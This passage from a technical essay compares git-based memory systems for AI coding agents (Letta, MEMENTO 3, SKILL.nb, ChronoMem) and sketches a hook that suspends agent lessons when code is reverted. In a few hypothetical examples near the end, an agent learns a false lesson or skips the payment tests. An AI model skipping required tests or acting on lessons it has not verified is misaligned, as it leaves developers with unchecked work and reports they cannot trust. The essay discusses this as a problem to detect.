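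Duan and colleagues chose releases because they made skills obsolete, so the study doesn't show how often that happens. It also didn't test whether agents worked better with the updated skills. In ordinary use, an obsolete skill loads without any warning, so the agent may never get a request to update it.

The study covers only new releases, but a revert can also leave skills that don't match the code. If the shop's agent changed the code in one commit and the skill in a later one, reverting only the code commit leaves a skill written for the newer version. An agent asked to repair the skill would have to adapt it to the older version, the reverse of the study's task.

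Git keeps the old text, so if the code and the skill changed in the same commit, one revert restores both exactly and no model has to judge which lines are false. However, a lesson is easier to withdraw if it has its own commit, as the first section explained. If the two changes are committed separately with a shared label, the developer can revert the lesson alone, or search for the label and revert every commit that has it.

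### Separate repositories for memory

The agent platform Letta keeps all its agents' memory in git. According to Letta's *MemFS*, each agent has its own repository of Markdown files, with its skills in a subfolder. The agent edits a local copy with ordinary file tools, and every edit becomes a commit. For agents that run in Letta's cloud service, the commits also go to a hosted repository, so the same memory is available on other computers.

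Several agents can write to this memory at once. Letta's announcement, *Context Repositories*, describes a background process that periodically reviews recent conversations and saves what seems important. The process works in its own git worktree, so it doesn't disturb the running agent, and merges its commits back automatically. When a new agent learns from old Claude Code or Codex sessions, several subagents each read part of those sessions in separate worktrees and then merge their notes.

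Letta leaves merge conflicts to git's normal procedures, which can't detect a contradiction between two files. If one subagent wrote in `testing.md` that the payment tests fail at random, and another wrote in `payments.md` that they fail when the test server is down, git would merge both notes without reporting a conflict.

Reorganising memory can also make a bad lesson harder to remove. Letta's agents can back up a messy memory, then split large files and merge duplicates. If this moves a bad lesson to another file, reverting the commit that introduced the lesson will probably produce a conflict, and any copy in a merged note will remain. Restoring the whole memory to an earlier commit would still work, but it would also discard later lessons.

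Letta's memory repository belongs to the agent rather than the project, and the documentation doesn't describe any link between a memory commit and the related code commit. The agent can search past conversations, which are stored separately from the memory files, so a reverted note may still exist there. The announcement doesn't report any evaluation of task success or rollback.

Git Context Controller applies the same idea to an agent's reasoning traces, which the agent can commit, branch and merge, according to *ChronoMem*. This should make it easy to abandon a failed line of thought. But merging two traces carries the same risk as merging Letta's notes, because text that merges cleanly can still contradict itself.

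### Checks that outlast the first approval

Two other designs focus on the checks a new version must pass. In *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an agent learns the rules of an unfamiliar game. It writes its current understanding in a Markdown rulebook and turns that into a Python program that predicts what each action will do. When a prediction is wrong, the agent revises the rules, the program or both.

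The agent adopts the new pair only if the program reproduces every observation recorded so far, including the latest unexpected one, and the model judges that the program matches the rulebook. If several pairs fit, the system can keep them in parallel and test them all on the same record without having to merge them.

On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player must discover, the agent completed all 25 public games with 44 per cent of the actions people needed. In Pong, it won three evaluated games 21 to 0. These experiments measured success at the task and didn't test rolling back to an earlier rulebook.

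Coding teams could copy the practice of keeping the evidence next to the rule so that someone can retest the rule later. Exact replay would be harder to copy because the games are deterministic, while a payment test that needs a server is not. Even a perfect replay can't distinguish between rules that fit the same record equally well. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, walls have so far appeared only in column 7, so the record fits both "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7". Similarly, a log of payment tests failing on one afternoon fits both "the payment tests fail at random" and "the test server was down".

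*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) stores an agent's procedures for using websites as numbered versions of a notebook. Each step has written instructions, sometimes code, and checks called gates that run before and after it. If a gate fails, the agent stops using the code for that step and follows the written instructions.

A procedure starts as provisional and becomes available for general use after validation. The system counts successful runs and accepted repairs. When a count crosses a threshold, the system reviews whether to turn a step into code, turn a coded step back into instructions, or retire the whole procedure. The stored version changes only if the update passes validation. Agents no longer retrieve retired versions, but the system keeps them for rollback and analysis.

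The agent completed 53.7 per cent of the tasks in WebArena-Verified, a benchmark of website tasks, which was 3.9 percentage points more than the next-best method. In three further runs it retained 91.7 per cent of its successes. Repairs fixed 72.9 per cent of later failures. They broke 4.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 15 to 17 per cent for other methods with lasting memory. None of these figures comes from restoring a retired version.

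A test with GitLab, a website for hosting code, is more relevant to reverts because the software changed while the agent's procedures stayed the same. On version 16.11, procedures learned on version 15.7 scored 1.7 points lower than those learned on 16.11. On version 18.9, they scored 0.6 points higher than those learned on 18.9. The best of the other methods with lasting memory lost about 11 points on both newer versions.

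Gates could therefore protect the shop from some obsolete skills without any record of commits. If a revert removes `make test-payments`, a gate that checks for the command would fail, and the agent would fall back on the instruction to run the payment tests. But a gate can't catch a bad lesson that the agent can still follow, such as skipping the payment tests, which is possible whatever state the code is in.

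### Choosing a past version from a description

ChronoMem is the only one of these designs with published results from a direct test of rollback. It saves a snapshot of the entire memory and a short description of the change each time the agent writes to it, and it rolls back by restoring a whole snapshot. Each user's writes happen one at a time and the history has no branches, so merge conflicts don't arise.

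A user can ask it to go back to before a certain event. It searches the descriptions by keyword and by meaning, and combines the two rankings with the formula

RRF(v) = 1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are version v's places in the two lists, and 60 is the usual constant. A version in third place on both lists scores 0.0317 and beats one in first and tenth place, which scores 0.0307. Another model can then reorder the best candidates. ChronoMem restores the chosen snapshot and removes later versions from the history, like a hard reset in git.

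*ChronoMem* tests this with two long-conversation benchmarks, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. Each system reads the whole conversation, is asked to go back to an earlier point, and then answers questions as if the later part had never happened. The table gives the range across three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Method | LoCoMo (F₁ of answers) | MemoryAgentBench (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
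| Ask the model to ignore later events | 1–3% | 0–1% |
| The same, with the full history in the prompt | 14–21% | 15–25% |
| Search memory for relevant entries | 19–29% | 31–36% |
| Restore a snapshot | 31–39% | 45–55% |

This is good evidence that telling a small model to forget something works much worse than removing it from memory. Larger models may follow such an instruction better, and the conversations don't involve code.

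The choice of snapshot was much less reliable. ChronoMem picked exactly the right one for 20.5 per cent of the LoCoMo requests. For MemoryAgentBench, the paper's table gives 33.4 per cent and its text 39.4. Answers were often right anyway, presumably because neighbouring snapshots contain mostly the same facts. The paper doesn't report results for runs given the correct snapshot's ID, which would have shown how much the wrong choices reduced accuracy. Until the search improves, a tool should show the user what will disappear before it restores a snapshot.

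ChronoMem can also restore a snapshot by its ID, which involves no guessing. With a recorded link from a code commit to a memory entry, a coding team could skip the search.

### A hook that suspends lessons

A team could create that link with ordinary git features. In this sketch, the shop keeps its lessons in the project's repository, one file each. At the start of a task, the harness creates a permanent change ID, such as `c-318`. It can't use the commit's hash, because the agent often writes a lesson before the commit exists. The harness adds the ID to the message of every commit from that task and to the header of every lesson:

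```
id: lesson-52
change: c-318
session: s-9031
parents: lesson-40
status: active
```

The session line leads to the transcript, and the parents line lists earlier lessons that the agent had opened, as in the lineage graph described earlier. When a developer reverts a commit, the following happens:

1. A hook finds the change ID of the reverted commit and adds it to the message of the new one.
2. A script finds all lessons with that ID, along with every lesson derived from them, and sets their status to `suspended`.
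3. The harness stops loading these lessons, including the names and descriptions of skills.
4. A developer or an agent tests each lesson against the restored code, then reactivates, repairs or deletes it.

Git has no hook specifically for reverts, but it can run a script after every commit that checks whether the commit is a revert. Cloning a repository doesn't copy its hooks, so the script should also run on the server whenever the main branch changes.

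Suppose the shop reverts `c-318`, the change that moved the payment tests to `make test-payments`. Three lessons include its ID, and a fourth is derived from one of them.

| Suspended lesson | How to test it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Run the payment tests with `make test-payments`" | Look for the command | Delete |
| "Start the test server before the payment tests" | Run the tests with the server off, then on | Reactivate |
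| "The payment tests fail at random" | Run them repeatedly with the server on | Delete |
| Release skill that calls `make test-payments` | Follow its steps | Replace the command |

The hook caught the false claim about random failures only because the agent happened to write it during the same task. If the agent had written it in a session that changed no code, the lesson would have had no change ID, and reverting `c-318` would not have affected it.

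When the developer withdraws a lesson instead of code, the script should list the commits from sessions that loaded the lesson. It shouldn't revert them automatically, since most will also contain sound work.

### Rebases, squashed merges and branches

A rebase gives commits new hashes but normally keeps their messages, so the change IDs survive. Git's standard revert message contains the reverted commit's hash, which a rebase doesn't update, so the hook also writes the change ID into the revert's message.

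Squashing five commits into one may discard their IDs, as it does with Entire's session links, so the merge tool has to copy the IDs into the new message. Reverting the combined commit would then correctly suspend the lessons from all five, since it removes all five changes. But if a developer removes only one of the changes by hand, the script treats this as an ordinary edit and suspends nothing. Rechecking cited code before each use, as Copilot does, would catch some of these cases.

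A lesson can be true on one branch and false on another. The shop may revert `make test-payments` on the main branch and keep it on the branch for an older release. If the lessons are in the same repository as the code, each branch has its own copy of the status line, and merging the revert into another branch also merges the suspension.

A memory folder outside the repository has only one status line for all branches, so the harness has to work out the status when a session starts. Let P(B) be the changes that are on branch B and not currently reverted there, and let C(ℓ) be the changes that lesson ℓ depends on. The lesson should load if

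C(ℓ) ⊆ P(B)

or if it has passed a test on that branch since the revert. This rule also reactivates the lesson if someone later undoes the revert.

A feature branch that started before the revert is harder to handle. The agent may find `make test-payments` there and write a new lesson about it under a different ID, `c-400`. When the branch merges, the main branch still lacks the command, but the new lesson is active because nobody reverted `c-400`. The harness could prevent this by recording which lines each lesson describes and using git blame to find the change that introduced them. C(ℓ) would then contain both IDs, and the lesson would stay suspended. This works only for lessons about specific lines of code.

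### Lessons that stay true after a revert

The advice to start the test server is still correct after the revert, but the agent can't use it until someone has tested it. The delay matters most when the lesson explains why the change failed. Suppose the shop reverts a new refund system because it refunded some customers twice. During that work, the agent learned that the payment provider repeats requests after a timeout, so each refund needs a unique ID. If the hook suspends this lesson, the agent may repeat the mistake on its second attempt.

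The script could instead suspend only lessons that mention a file, command or function that the revert removes. It would leave the others active and flag them for a person to read. In the shop, this would suspend the two lessons that mention `make test-payments` and leave active the advice about the server, the lesson about refunds and "The payment tests fail at random". A revert by itself is no evidence against a claim like that last one. But if the team reverted the change because the agent had skipped tests, the developer would know the reason and the script could not detect it. The revert command could therefore prompt the developer to say whether a bad lesson caused the problem and, if so, suspend everything from that session.

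Either version of the scheme needs a test before a team relies on it. Researchers could start with the method of Duan and colleagues, moving from a newer release back to the older one and counting how many false lessons the script suspends and how many true ones it suspends by mistake. They should also add lessons that were false from the start. GitHub did something similar for Copilot by planting memories that contradicted the code. They would need to compare repeated runs of the restored agent with a clean reference agent, as in the previous section, to find out whether the agent's behaviour returns as well.
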